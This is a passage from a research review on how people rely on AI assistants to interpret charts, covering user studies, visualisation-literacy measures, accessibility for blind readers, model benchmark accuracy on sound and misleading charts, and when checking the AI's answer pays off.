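*Trustworthy by Design* (McKinley, Pandey and Ottley, 2025) asked 40 Americans to rank real charts by trustworthiness and explain their rankings. Clarity was the most common reason they gave for trusting a chart. Of the 37 people whose explanations were informative enough to analyse, 31 mentioned it. The study did not involve AI, and the reasons people state may differ from what sways them. Trusting clear charts makes some sense as a rule of thumb, because nobody can check a muddled one. But clarity is a poor guide to accuracy. For example, the unemployment chart whose axis starts at 3.5% is very clear but misleading.

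In *Vibe Visualizing*, eight of the 20 novices seemed to base their trust in ChatGPT on how clear its charts looked. One described a chart as "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although that participant's charts averaged 2.4 design flaws. Seven trusted ChatGPT because it appeared to do what they asked. This is weak evidence that a chart is sound, since software can produce the bar chart a user requested and still cut off the axis. ChatGPT also failed to follow instructions in 12 sessions, usually by fulfilling only part of a longer request. One participant asked how fuel efficiency had changed across car models and regions, and got a chart of the regions alone.

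Explanations in words can have a similar effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared LLM responses. People relied more on responses that included an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong, even though an explanation gives readers more material in which to find a mistake. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies, so they were reading it, but a coherent explanation of a wrong answer gave them no inconsistency to notice.

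If a chart assistant reports that unemployment tripled and adds that car makers have been cutting jobs, the second claim may be true and will make the first more believable. A picture can also make a claim more believable. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025) found that users of the question-answering system LinkQ often cited its visualisations as reasons for believing a false answer.

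### Checking needs the skill that the reader lacks

People tend to consult an assistant about charts they find hard, which makes its replies difficult for them to judge. Some participants in *Vibe Visualizing* considered a chart clear if they could make out the labels and marks, even if it had a truncated axis or misleading colours. Thirteen participants made at least one request that was ambiguous or would spoil the chart, such as giving each of 700 data points its own colour. Participants could not always fix the faults they noticed. Of 16 attempts to remove visual clutter, 11 failed, and one participant complained that a small adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart".

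Lee and colleagues explored whether people who take charge of the design get better charts than people who leave it to the AI. They clustered the 60 sessions into two groups according to participants' behaviour, including how often they specified a design, stated a goal or questioned the output. In 23 "Delegator" sessions, participants specified no chart design and asked no questions about the output, and they sent an average of 1.5 prompts. In 37 "Decision-maker" sessions, they did at least one of these things and averaged 3.8 prompts.

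Taking more initiative did not lead to detectably fewer flaws. Charts averaged 1.59 flaws in Decision-maker sessions and 1.33 in Delegator sessions. Both figures are below the 1.89 reported for all charts together, so the two analyses must have counted or averaged flaws differently. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.26 to 0.78, so 60 sessions are too few to tell whether more initiative goes with slightly fewer flaws per chart or with as many as 0.78 more.

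Other differences were larger. All the unusable charts came from Decision-maker sessions, which also contained far more faulty or ambiguous requests. In Delegator sessions, ChatGPT offered more unrequested interpretations (0.41 per response against 0.16) and analysed the data less consistently. Delegating therefore left participants with more claims to check, but they asked nothing about the output in those sessions.

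Participants decided for themselves how to work, so an association between session type and outcome cannot show that the behaviour caused the outcome. The outcome could also have influenced the behaviour. Four of the 22 unusable charts came from opening prompts, and a person who gets an unusable chart at once has good reason to start giving instructions, which counts as taking initiative. Participants may also have intervened more when they wanted a more ambitious chart. Six of them changed roles between tasks, so the labels do not describe fixed types of people. And since Lee and colleagues compared the groups on 27 outcomes, a few differences could be due to chance. To find out whether initiative helps, researchers would have to randomly assign people to specify the design or delegate it, with the same data and task. Until then, there is little support for advising novices to stay in control,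 at least without also teaching them what a good chart looks like.

Professionals have more of the necessary skill, and they report using it. In *Vibe Analysis*, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 visualisation practitioners in eight countries, most of whom said they did not fully trust the LLMs they used. Five spot-checked the output, for instance by comparing a few data points with the source, and five looked at summary statistics such as the minimum and maximum. Three went back to the raw data, and four ran the code the LLM had written. A newspaper reader with a screenshot has neither the data nor the code, so can do none of this. Practitioners sometimes lack the code too, because chatbots often show a finished chart without it, and some practitioners who work in Excel or Tableau could not read it anyway.

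These accounts are self-reports. Eight of the novices in *Vibe Visualizing* also voiced doubts about ChatGPT, and one said that it could "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong". They might have seemed careful from the interviews alone, but their logs contain almost no checking. Logs of the professionals' work might also show little checking.

Practitioners also worry that people will lose the skill of designing visualisations. Some who teach told Spivak and colleagues that students use LLMs as a shortcut and do not learn to design good ones. One practitioner refused to use an LLM for ideas at all, and another felt that it had begun to direct their thinking. But a third said LLMs had improved their skills and moved them from ready-made software to programming. The interviews did not measure skill, so they do not show which experience is more common. Interviewees had many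 tactics for dealing with errors, including starting a new chat and breaking a task into steps, but very few for dealing with overreliance or a failure to learn.

### Nothing prompts a check unless an error is visible

Readers who can check an AI interpretation still need a reason to. Participants in *Vibe Visualizing* mostly reacted after something had visibly gone wrong, and they rated their intention to verify ChatGPT's output at only 2.93 out of 5. ChatGPT rarely gave them a reason to check. It did not identify any of the 42 unusable or less usable charts as a problem. In 12 cases it did not mention the fault, and in the other 30 it suggested an improvement but presented it as optional. It identified a problem in only eight of the 32 faulty or ambiguous requests.

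ChatGPT's wording also gave participants few specific claims to check against the chart. Lee and colleagues sorted its interpretations into Lundgard and Satyanarayan's four levels of statement. For 53 of the 178 charts, ChatGPT described a perceived pattern such as a "sharp decrease", and for 36 it used knowledge from outside the data. It stated a plain fact, such as a highest value or a difference, for only nine. "Sharp" could describe almost any decrease, so it is harder to check than "5%", which a reader can see at a glance is wrong if the bar ends at 4%.

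Professionals also rely heavily on errors being visible. Eight of the 18 practitioners in *Vibe Analysis* said they look for things that seem wrong, which was the most common check and which one of them called "the sniff test". They can notice this way that an LLM left a state unshaded on a map, but not the error that another practitioner considered most common, in which the code runs but groups the data incorrectly or uses an unsuitable default setting, and the result looks fine at first glance.

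People catch more of a chatbot's errors when something outside the conversation gives them a reason to look. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 participants, half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, though they still accepted more than half of it. Given this increase, some of the usual acceptance must come from not trying, or from not suspecting that the chatbot could be wrong. Because the experiment combined money with feedback, it does not show which of them mattered, and chart readers seldom get either.

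## Identifying the readers most likely to depend on the AI

Researchers often say, without testing it, that the least skilled readers depend most on AI, as would be expected if checking its interpretations takes skill. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025), which analysed over 16,000 responses from vision-language models and found that they often misinterpret misleading charts, raises particular concern about users with limited visual literacy. Choe and colleagues suspected that low literacy and low motivation explained their participants' drop in insights. The results are less clear-cut in the few studies that measured readers' abilities.

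### Why low literacy looks like the main risk

A reader who has never heard of a truncated axis has no basis for disputing a claim that unemployment tripled, based on a chart whose axis starts at 3.5%. She also will not ask where the axis starts, and a passive assistant may never bring it up.

Both points are plausible, but "hit hardest" can mean several things. Suppose an assistant answers 9 out of 10 chart questions correctly, and two readers accept all its answers. One would get 4 right alone and the other 8, so the weaker reader gets five more correct answers with the assistant and the stronger reader gets one more. If the question the assistant gets wrong is no harder than the rest, the weaker reader had about a 40% chance of answering it correctly alone, and the stronger reader about 80%. The stronger reader therefore loses more by overrelying. The weaker reader may still accept more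 wrong answers or miss more practice, but a study would have to measure those effects separately from the gain in score.

### Managers with a chatbot or a dashboard

The most direct test of data literacy is *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, an experiment with 134 industrial managers. They all made decisions from the same year of simulated factory data, using either a dashboard or a chatbot built on GPT-4o, now an old model. The first of three tasks was to find the day with the lowest consumption. The other two required weighing more information and had more than one defensible answer, so accuracy on those tasks means agreement with the researchers' scoring rules.

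| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simplest) | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| 2 | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| 3 (hardest) | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Chatbot users were reliably faster only on the first task. Accuracy over all three tasks differed by 2.6 percentage points, which was not significant. The paper is inconsistent about accuracy on the first task, reporting a confidence interval for the chatbot's lead that excludes zero but later calling the lead not significant. Chatbot users found the work less demanding, but this advantage was less than half as large on the hardest task as on the simplest. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain part of the change across tasks.

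The researchers predicted that managers with low data literacy would benefit most from using the AI chatbot instead of the dashboard. They found no such pattern for workload (p = 0.125) or time (p = 0.90). For accuracy, an overall test suggested that literacy made some difference (p = 0.045), but the planned comparison between the high and low groups did not confirm it (p = 0.106). The least literate managers may still have gained the most accuracy from the chatbot. In an exploratory comparison, they scored 12.4 points higher with it than with the dashboard, while the other groups showed no reliable difference.

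It would not show that they relied on the chatbot appropriately, because the researchers asked about intentions and did not record whether anyone accepted a wrong answer. Chatbot users were no more willing than dashboard users to act on what they had learned from their interface alone, but they were more willing to do so if they could first verify it with another analytical tool (p = 0.009). The questions were new and unvalidated, and the researchers did not test whether the answers varied with literacy. It is also easier to say one would verify something than to do it, as the novices in *Vibe Visualizing* showed.

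The measure of literacy is weak too. Managers rated their own data skills on a seven-point scale, and the "low" group included everyone who averaged 5 or less, so some of them had rated themselves above the midpoint. Over three-quarters of the sample had a university degree. The researchers also excluded 24 people who failed comprehension or attention checks, and these may be the sort of people who accept an answer without reading it properly. The experiment is fair evidence that self-rated literacy does not predict which competent managers benefit from AI, but it is weak evidence about newspaper readers who cannot follow a line chart. *The Effects of Generative AI Agents and Scaffolding on Enhancing Students' Comprehension*, which dealt with visualisation literacy more specifically, also found no interaction with it.

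### Skill with generative AI

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Chatting with a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, measured a different ability, generative AI literacy, using a 20-question test instead of self-ratings. Their 81 participants, all current or former medical or nursing students, then interpreted three displays of how two nurses had handled a simulated ward: a bar chart of time spent on tasks, a network of who talked to whom, and a map combining position, speech and heart rate. After a first round without help, participants received new data and one of two chatbots. The conventional chatbot only answered questions, while the scaffolding chatbot led them through the displays by asking questions and giving feedback.

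After each round, participants answered six questions about the displays. The median score rose from 3 to 4 with the conventional chatbot and from 3 to 5 with the scaffolding one, but the difference in improvement between the groups was not significant (p = 0.14). No group did the second round without help, so practice may explain some of the gain.

People with higher AI literacy improved more in both groups. Jin and colleagues report an extra 0.19 points of improvement for each point of AI literacy with the conventional chatbot, against 0.08 with the scaffolding chatbot. They conclude that scaffolding makes people less dependent on their AI skills. However, the two numbers are not directly comparable. The equation for the conventional chatbot is

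improvement = 2.16 − 0.36B + 0.19L − 0.05BL,

where B is the reader's first-round score and L is AI literacy. Each point of literacy therefore adds 0.19 − 0.05B, which equals 0.19 only for someone who scored zero in the first round. For someone who scored 1 it is 0.14, and at the median score of 3 it is just 0.04, which is less than with the scaffolding chatbot.

The result suggests, more narrowly, that AI literacy matters most for people who read charts poorly and have an assistant that waits for questions. Ten extra points of AI literacy are associated with about 1.4 extra points of improvement out of six among readers who scored 1 in the first round, but only 0.4 among those who scored 3. Jin and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling, because people who start high have less room to improve. The pattern is tentative, because the group with this assistant had only 41 people and there was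 no direct test of the difference between the chatbots.

Fourteen of the 41 people with the conventional chatbot also made little use of it, exchanging too few messages for the researchers to analyse, whereas all 40 people with the scaffolding chatbot exchanged enough. People given an assistant will not necessarily depend on it, and a study that looks only for overreliance will miss those who hardly use it.

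### Readers who cannot check by eye

A blind reader may know how a truncated axis misleads people but have no way to tell whether a particular chart has one. Elavsky and Bearfield (2025), in *Playing telephone with generative models*, call this "verification disability". They attribute it to the situation rather than the person, so sighted users have it too when a system gives them no adequate way to test its output. Reliance is then "compelled" because the user has no reasonable alternative. Trusting a mostly correct model gives better results overall than always distrusting it, but leaves the user exposed to its errors.

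The blind users interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) were generally sceptical of AI descriptions, but they often turned to AI when they had nothing to check it against. A reader can be sceptical of AI in general and still not know which of its answers are wrong. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites research in which blind and low-vision people who believed an AI recogniser were almost as certain of its wrong outputs as of its right ones.

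Errors in AI descriptions of charts are common enough to matter. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (2026) compared three models' descriptions of charts with the underlying data. In statements the models labelled as directly supported, about 22% of the numbers did not match the data, although some may have been correct calculations. Supplying data tables, captions and similar material improved the match for two models, but some mismatches remained.

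*Touching or Chatting* followed 12 blind and low-vision people as they learned about violin plots, which show the shape of a distribution, and clustered heatmaps, which group similar rows and columns of a shaded grid. Seven had data-intensive careers, so this was not a low-literacy group. Participants had written instructions and an LLM assistant for both types of chart, and a 3D-printed model to touch for only one of them. They then used the assistant to explore new data in each type of chart.

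Four participants asked the assistant nothing while learning either chart type, and five asked about only one. One participant found the violin plot difficult but stayed silent "because I don't know what to ask it". She is the only one recorded as giving that reason. Most of the others said the instructions were clear enough, yet their later answers were not always correct. Their problem is harder for a designer to detect, because readers who believe they have understood give no sign of needing help.

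Touching a model seemed to improve people's questions. One participant asked about extremes, averages and ranges in the heatmap, which she had learned by touch, but asked only broad or misdirected questions about the violin plot. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred learning with the model. However, it did not improve their test answers about how the charts work, of which 30% were fully correct with the model and 32% without it. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit.

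Readers who cannot look back at the chart interpret it actively by choosing what to ask, predicting the answer and checking the reply another way. With the unemployment chart, a blind reader could use a screen reader to get the values 4% and 5% from a data table, work out that the rate rose by a quarter, and reject the claim that it "tripled" without knowing how tall the bars are. She could then ask where the axis starts to learn what impression the chart gives her sighted colleagues.

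Without a table, she could ask the assistant about something she already knows, or ask a sighted person. *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026) recommends comparing different models' outputs and consulting colleagues, though two models may misread an axis in the same way. Touch may also help. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites a study in which blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored images by touch, layer by layer, than when they read captions.

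The remedy for blind readers is to keep the assistant and add a second way to reach the data, so that they no longer have to trust the assistant. Without it, they may lose access to the chart itself, which a sighted reader would still have. Participants in *Touching or Chatting* rated the assistant's helpfulness with new data at 4.75 out of 5, and one pointed out that printing a tactile chart on a whim is still some way off. Elavsky and Bearfield suggest that practitioners sometimes forgo generative models in accessibility work, but their advice is for people who make charts and could describe them properly themselves.

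### Four traits that "literacy" conceals

Four traits help a reader check the claim that weak manufacturing caused a sharp rise in unemployment. Visualisation literacy helps the reader judge whether the rise was sharp, and subject knowledge helps them judge whether weak manufacturing caused it. Skill with AI lets them suspect that the explanation came from the model's training and ask for evidence. Motivation determines whether they make these checks.

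Most evidence on how subject knowledge affects reliance on AI comes from tasks other than chart reading. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 professionals. Experts more often broke tasks down, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied and pasted, delegated and reviewed the output superficially. The ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to reduce task completion. Expertise does not guarantee care, since *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* found overtrust among experts using LinkQ.

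*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) argues that skill with AI leads people to verify more but not to use AI less. Jin and colleagues measured comprehension rather than verification, so their results fit that view only loosely. Motivation is the easiest trait to overlook, because people are usually motivated while taking an ability test. An analyst who scores full marks on a chart test may check nothing at work when less motivated. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong advice when they had a bonus and feedback, neither of which could have made them much better at reasoning.

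### A short screening procedure

A teacher can screen a whole class, and the designer of a public tool can test a sample of intended users. Both can use the scores to decide what support the assistant must provide, but a low score is no reason to deny anyone access to the assistant.

| What to establish | What to ask or test | What a poor result implies |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the chart | "How do you read charts now: by eye, with magnification, by touch or with a screen reader?" | A reader who cannot check by eye needs a data table or another second route to the data. |
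| Visualisation literacy | The mini-VLAT without its time limit, plus a few CALVI items | Low on both: the reader needs help with the basics. Low only on CALVI: the assistant must point out a chart's flaws unprompted. |
| Subject knowledge | Two or three questions without a chart, such as "Can the unemployment rate rise when nobody loses a job?" | The reader cannot judge causes and context, so the assistant must separate these from what the chart shows. |
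| Skill with AI | Jin and colleagues' test, or "Write three questions you would ask an assistant about this chart" | The reader may get little from an assistant that waits for questions. |
| Motivation | "What will you use the answer for, and what would a mistake cost?" | Ability scores will overstate how much the reader checks. |

The unemployment rate can rise even when nobody loses a job, because people who start looking for work count as unemployed. A reader who knows this is less likely to accept that a rise must mean layoffs.

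Removing the time limit from the mini-VLAT matters because *Testing the Test* (2024) found that experts in other fields who did well on it seemed to be better at coping with stress and time pressure, and not necessarily better at reading charts. Language and culture also affect scores. *Improving Low-Vision Chart Accessibility via On-Cursor Visual Context* (2026), which used the mini-VLAT with low-vision readers, cites work in which adapting the test for Ukrainian speakers made it more accurate. The test's questions are pictures, so it does not suit blind readers. They can instead explain in their own words how a type of chart works, as participants did in *Touching or Chatting*.

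One person's VLAT score should be interpreted cautiously. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) gives the full test's reliability as 0.76, where 1 would mean no measurement error. The typical error in an individual score is therefore about half the standard deviation among test-takers (√(1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.49). This is precise enough for comparing groups, but not for labelling someone who scores just below average.

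No study has validated this combination of questions, and none of the questions tests what a reader does when an assistant is wrong. A good final item would be a familiar kind of chart with a prepared AI interpretation that contains one error. A reader with good scores who accepts the error probably needs a reason to check the AI more than they need another lesson on charts. If a reader with poor scores catches the error, the designer should ask how, because the answer may suggest a check that other readers could use.

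## Deciding how much reliance the AI's accuracy justifies

A reader who accepts an AI's interpretation without checking it may be using the better source. Most people reasonably take a pharmacist's word on a dose without reading the drug trials. If a model reads charts more accurately than the person asking, that person will get more right answers by deferring, and most of the effort of checking would go into answers that were already right.

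The definition of overreliance makes deferring to AI look worse than it is. It counts every acceptance of a wrong answer, but readers have to decide whether to accept an answer before they know if it is wrong. A reader who always defers to a model that is right 95 times in 100 will overrely five times in 100, but may have no better policy. Whether she has one depends on how accurate the model is on the kind of chart in front of her, how many of its errors she would catch, and whether she wants anything besides a correct answer.

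### Models now read sound charts better than most people

In early 2025 the case for deferring to AI was weak. Pandey and Ottley (2025), in *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests*, tested four models on the VLAT, which uses sound charts, and CALVI, which uses misleading ones. The best model on the VLAT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 67.9% of the questions correctly, about the same as the average person. On CALVI no model scored above 30%, which is close to guessing and below the human average of 39%. Scores also varied widely by chart type, ranging from 76% to 96% on line charts but from 19% to 61% on bubble charts.

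Later that year, *Charts-of-Thought* (Das, Tarun and Mueller, 2025) found that better instructions made a large difference. Its prompt told models to extract the chart's data, sort it and verify it before answering. With this prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50.17 on the 53-question VLAT, compared with a human baseline of 28.82. People average 35 correct answers, but the baseline is lower because the test's standard scoring deducts points for wrong answers to offset guessing. The prompt raised Claude's score by 13.5%, which implies a score of about 44 without the prompt, roughly level with the best people in the study that set the baseline.

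Memorization could have inflated such scores, because the VLAT was public before these models existed. GPT-4.5 answered nine of the original questions in exactly the published wording. Das and colleagues therefore redrew the charts with new data, and the structured prompt still helped.

In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also made new charts, and asked each of their 53 questions 120 times, varying the order of the answer options. Gemini 3 Flash was right 93.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1%, and each beat the general public on 47 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.9%, but that figure is too low because the model tended to discuss every option before choosing one, and the scoring script marked such replies wrong. Adding worked examples to the prompt sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, so readers probably gain little now from learning special prompts.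 The human scores come from the original test, which had different charts and a time limit, so the size of the models' lead is uncertain.

Charts in everyday use are harder for AI to read. *Detecting and Understanding Ambiguity in Visualizations with Role-Playing Vision Language Model Interpretations* (Chan, Kuo and colleagues, August 2026) tested nine models on 689 questions about real, public-facing charts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate, at 55.3%. Gemini 3.6 Flash was the most accurate, at 83.2%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (81.9%), GPT 5.6 Sol (80.3%) and Claude Opus 5 (79.7%). It scored 88% on bar charts and 71% on stacked area charts, though only 14 questions covered the latter. Gemini 3.6 Flash is a mid-range model that cost about half as much to run as Claude Opus 5 and less than a third as much as GPT 5.6 Sol, so a model's price is a poor guide to how well it reads charts.

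Models have kept improving. On CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, the unofficial site jc-aiwiki lists Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 88.9% without tools and 93.5% with them. It lists the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.5% and 89.9%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports further improvements in vision. When the chart is sound and the question has one correct answer, the premise of the objection is now true for most adults.

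### The errors fall on particular questions

Errors are concentrated on certain questions, so an average of 91% does not give the chance that a particular answer is right. GPT-5.2 Pro was right every time on 41 of Seto and colleagues' 53 questions and almost never right on a few others. It failed in all 120 attempts to find the extreme value in a stacked area chart, whereas 97% of the public had answered the original question correctly. On a comparison between regions of a shaded map, it was right 1% of the time, against 92% for the public. All three models did badly at reading a value from a scatterplot. People also did badly on some questions that models answered well. Only 15% of the public could read the value of one layer in a stacked area chart, a task on which GPT and Gemini never failed.

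A flaw in one of the new questions could explain a few of these results, particularly where all three models failed. But if the pattern is real, a reader learns very little by asking the same question again and getting the same answer. In that case, people can also sometimes catch the mistakes of an AI that reads charts better than they do, because different things are difficult for people and for AI.

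Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, examined how such mistakes arise. They put 53 questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL, with the answer options in five orders, and classified the 309 wrong answers among the 1,060 replies. Some were errors of perception. For instance, a model could find the right region on a shaded map but match its colour to the wrong band of the legend, reporting 4–6% instead of 6–8%. Others were errors of reasoning, such as reading two values correctly as 79 and 60 and then concluding that the first was smaller. A reader can spot that contradiction from the text alone, but has to look at the map to notice the wrong band. In a pilot with 20 questions, Claude's accuracy varied between 67% and 79% when only the order of the answer options changed.

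### Misleading charts mislead models as well

*The Perils of Chart Deception* tested ten models on misleading charts, using prompts that didn't warn of the deception. The researchers charted 800 datasets twice, once with a sound design and once with a misleading one, and asked each model the same neutral question about both versions. An upside-down axis significantly shifted the answers of all ten models, distorted proportions shifted those of nine, and a truncated axis shifted those of seven, including all five commercial models. Of these five, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected, with significant shifts on three of the eight misleading designs, compared with six for GPT-4o. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more robust.

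Correll and colleagues found that a truncated axis also sways people. A reader who checks the model's answer against the bars may therefore make the same error as the model and take the agreement as confirmation.

Asking a model directly whether a chart is misleading is of limited help. Seto and colleagues gave their three models 2,855 misleading charts and a list of possible flaws with definitions, and told them to name every flaw that applied. They also included 285 charts from which they had removed the flaw. Claude did best. Its typical answer was exactly right for 21 combinations of flaw and chart type, but entirely wrong for 20. The corresponding numbers were 6 and 17 for GPT, and 2 and 10 for Gemini.

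Claude reported 250 flaws in the 285 corrected charts, GPT reported 418, and Gemini reported 625, which is more than two per chart. The most common complaint was that something was too small, which is partly a matter of opinion, so some of these false alarms may be fair criticism. But a reader who gets two warnings about every sound chart will soon start ignoring them. Gemini also scored highest at reading charts, so a model's accuracy on sound charts doesn't indicate how well it can judge a suspect one.

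The evidence for deferring to AI is therefore much stronger for sound charts than for misleading ones. But it does not show that people would do better than current models on misleading charts, because Seto and colleagues had no human results for the same task and the CALVI comparison is nearly two years old.

### Claims that go beyond the chart

Benchmarks test assistants on questions that the chart can answer. An assistant's reply to an open request often includes claims that go beyond the chart, and no accuracy score covers those. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee and colleagues reran the opening prompts from the novices' 60 ChatGPT sessions on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same three coders then looked for claims that a reader would struggle to confirm from the charts the systems had drawn.

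| What the coders counted | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the chart does not support | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Claims the chart supports but its poor design obscures | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Interpretations that use outside knowledge | 18 | 21 | 26 |

A claim without support in the chart can still be true. For example, ChatGPT commented on film budgets beside a chart that showed only return on investment, but the dataset did contain budgets. Some of Claude's claims were wrong. It reported analysing 719 films when the file had 709 rows, and described the "strong downward slope" of a chart that had failed to load.

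Stating more facts did not necessarily mean making more unsupported claims. Gemini stated plain facts in response to 56 of the prompts and ChatGPT in response to only 6, yet Gemini made a third as many unsupported claims. The difference in unsupported claims may be smaller than it looks, because Lee and colleagues repeat ChatGPT's counts of 12 and 13 elsewhere without limiting them to the opening prompts. If those counts cover whole sessions, the comparison is unfair to ChatGPT.

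All three systems brought in outside knowledge. This is often useful, since a chart of fuel economy makes more sense to someone who knows about the oil crisis. It becomes a problem when the text moves from the data to the history without marking the change. In a passage interpreting a chart, Claude called Japanese cars the "clear winners of the 1970s oil crisis era". The chart could show that these cars used less fuel, but not that they were the era's winners, or why. A reader who has rightly learned to trust the model's numbers may also trust the sentence that follows them.

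### What checking adds

Some invented figures show how much a reader can gain by checking. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. A reader who checks every answer corrects half of the AI's errors, but also wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers. Deferring gives 90% accuracy, and checking gives

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.905,

or 90.5%. The reader gains one right answer for every 200 charts. At a minute per check, that is more than three hours' work.

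Now suppose the AI is right only 30% of the time on misleading charts, and the reader checks equally well. Deferring gives 30%, and checking gives

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.635,

or 63.5%. The same minute of work is now worth 67 times as much, because there are far more errors to correct and far fewer right answers to spoil.

Checking raises accuracy only if the reader corrects more wrong answers than she makes right answers wrong. With these rates, this happens when the AI's accuracy is below 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same reader would lower accuracy to 92.75%. As models improve, a reader who wants only correct answers should overrule them less often, and only on strong evidence.

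Both assumptions about misleading charts are open to doubt. The 30% accuracy matches the best CALVI score of early 2025, and current models probably do better. If they are right 70% of the time, checking still raises accuracy to 81.5%. The assumption that readers correct half the errors may be too optimistic, since Shaw and Nave's participants rejected only about 20% of a chatbot's wrong advice when they had no special reason to be careful. A reader who corrects 20% of the errors would do worse on ordinary charts by checking than by deferring (87.5% against 90%), but checking would still raise her accuracy on misleading charts from 30% to 42.5%.

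Readers should therefore concentrate their checking on charts that are likely to mislead. At the original rates, someone who defers to the AI on 100 charts, 10 of them misleading, can expect 84 right answers, and someone who checks them all can expect 87.8. Checking only the 10 misleading charts gives 87.35, which is nearly nine-tenths of the improvement from checking all 100, with a tenth of the work.

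It is hard to know which 10 to check. Readers can't leave this to the assistant, because the models missed or invented so many flaws. But readers can take a few seconds to look at where each axis starts and which way it runs, which would reveal two of the three designs that shifted answers in the most models. The chart's source is another clue, because a campaign has more reason to exaggerate than a statistical office. Readers can also check particular parts of a reply, such as judgments of how large a change is or explanations of its cause.

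### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Even an AI that never made a mistake would leave some reasons for people to read charts themselves.

Some charts support several legitimate readings. Chan and colleagues call this interpretive ambiguity and distinguish it from misleading design. One of their charts shows how much time people spend alone at different ages. It can be read as showing that people are least alone between 25 and 45, or that time alone generally increases with age, especially after the mid-20s. These readings are compatible but would make different headlines. On the unemployment chart, "up by one percentage point" and "up by a quarter" are both exact, but a government and its opposition would choose different ones.

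Chan and colleagues generated readings of 24 public charts by having models play personas with different interests and outlooks. When they paired readings from different personas, 69% of the pairs described different aspects of the chart and 4% conflicted. No people took part, so the percentages do not estimate how often real readers disagree, but they do show how much a single answer can leave out. An assistant could list several readings, but the reader would still have to decide which matters for their purpose.

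People and models also notice different things in charts. Wang, Hoffswell and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Human Chart Takeaways and LLM Predictions?*, asked models to predict what people would conclude from small bar charts that showed the same data in four layouts. People tend to compare the same store across two companies in one layout but not in others. The models' predictions varied little with the layout but did vary with the topic, which made no such difference to people.

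These were GPT-4-generation models, and predicting other people's conclusions is a different task from explaining a chart, so current assistants may not behave the same way. If the difference persists, a reader who sees only the AI's summary may miss the comparison the designer arranged the bars to show, but may also learn of one she would have overlooked. Either way, she learns more by reading the chart herself as well as the summary than by relying on the summary alone.

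The reader may also need to be able to read charts herself. The calculation above treats the share of errors she corrects as fixed, but it depends on how well she reads charts. If she stops practising and her reading gets worse, checking will help her less when she comes across a misleading chart. The studies of mathematics and essay writing have mixed results on whether using AI weakens skills, and none of them settles the question for charts. Someone who is studying chart reading has a reason to limit her reliance without waiting for that evidence, because she misses the practice even when the AI's answer is correct.

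Finally, the reader may have to justify a decision. A manager who closes a plant based on a chart will have to explain why the decline was large enough to warrant closing it, and what the chart left out. That the AI is usually right is a reason to believe the numbers, but it doesn't answer either question. She could learn arguments from the assistant, but she would have to go back to the chart to judge whether they hold.

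### A rule for sorting uses

A direct answer from the AI is enough when the question has one correct answer, the chart is sound and of a familiar type, and a mistake would do little harm or would soon be noticed. If any of those conditions fails, the reader's own interpretation of the chart matters. It also matters when the reader is learning to read charts or will have to defend the conclusion, however accurate the AI is.

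| Use | Is a direct answer enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Asking what a colour stands for | Yes | There is one correct answer, and the legend is there to confirm it. |
| Looking up last year's unemployment rate in an official bar chart, out of curiosity | Yes | Models are accurate on such charts, and a mistake would cost little. |
| Copying 200 values from sound charts into a spreadsheet | Yes, after testing a few values from each type of chart | Errors cluster by chart type, so a small sample can expose a type the model misreads. |
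| Deciding whether unemployment "jumped", from a campaign leaflet | No | The chart may exaggerate, and "jumped" is a judgement. |
| Explaining why sales fell | No | The cause usually lies outside the chart. |
| Doing an exercise in a statistics course | No | The student needs the practice more than the answer. |
| Recommending a budget cut because of a trend | No | The person who recommends it has to justify it. |

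The rule applies to each question separately, so a reader can rely on the AI for one question and not for another in the same conversation. For example, an analyst can let the assistant read 12 monthly values from a well-made line chart, then decide for herself whether they show a trend worth reporting.

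## Choosing when the assistant should ask and when it should answer

When a direct answer is not enough, the assistant can still help, but it has to leave some of the reading to the reader. Designers can choose among at least five forms of help. For the unemployment chart with the axis that starts at 3.5%, they might look like this, from the least demanding to the most:

| Form of help | What the assistant does | What the reader has to do |
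|---|---|---|
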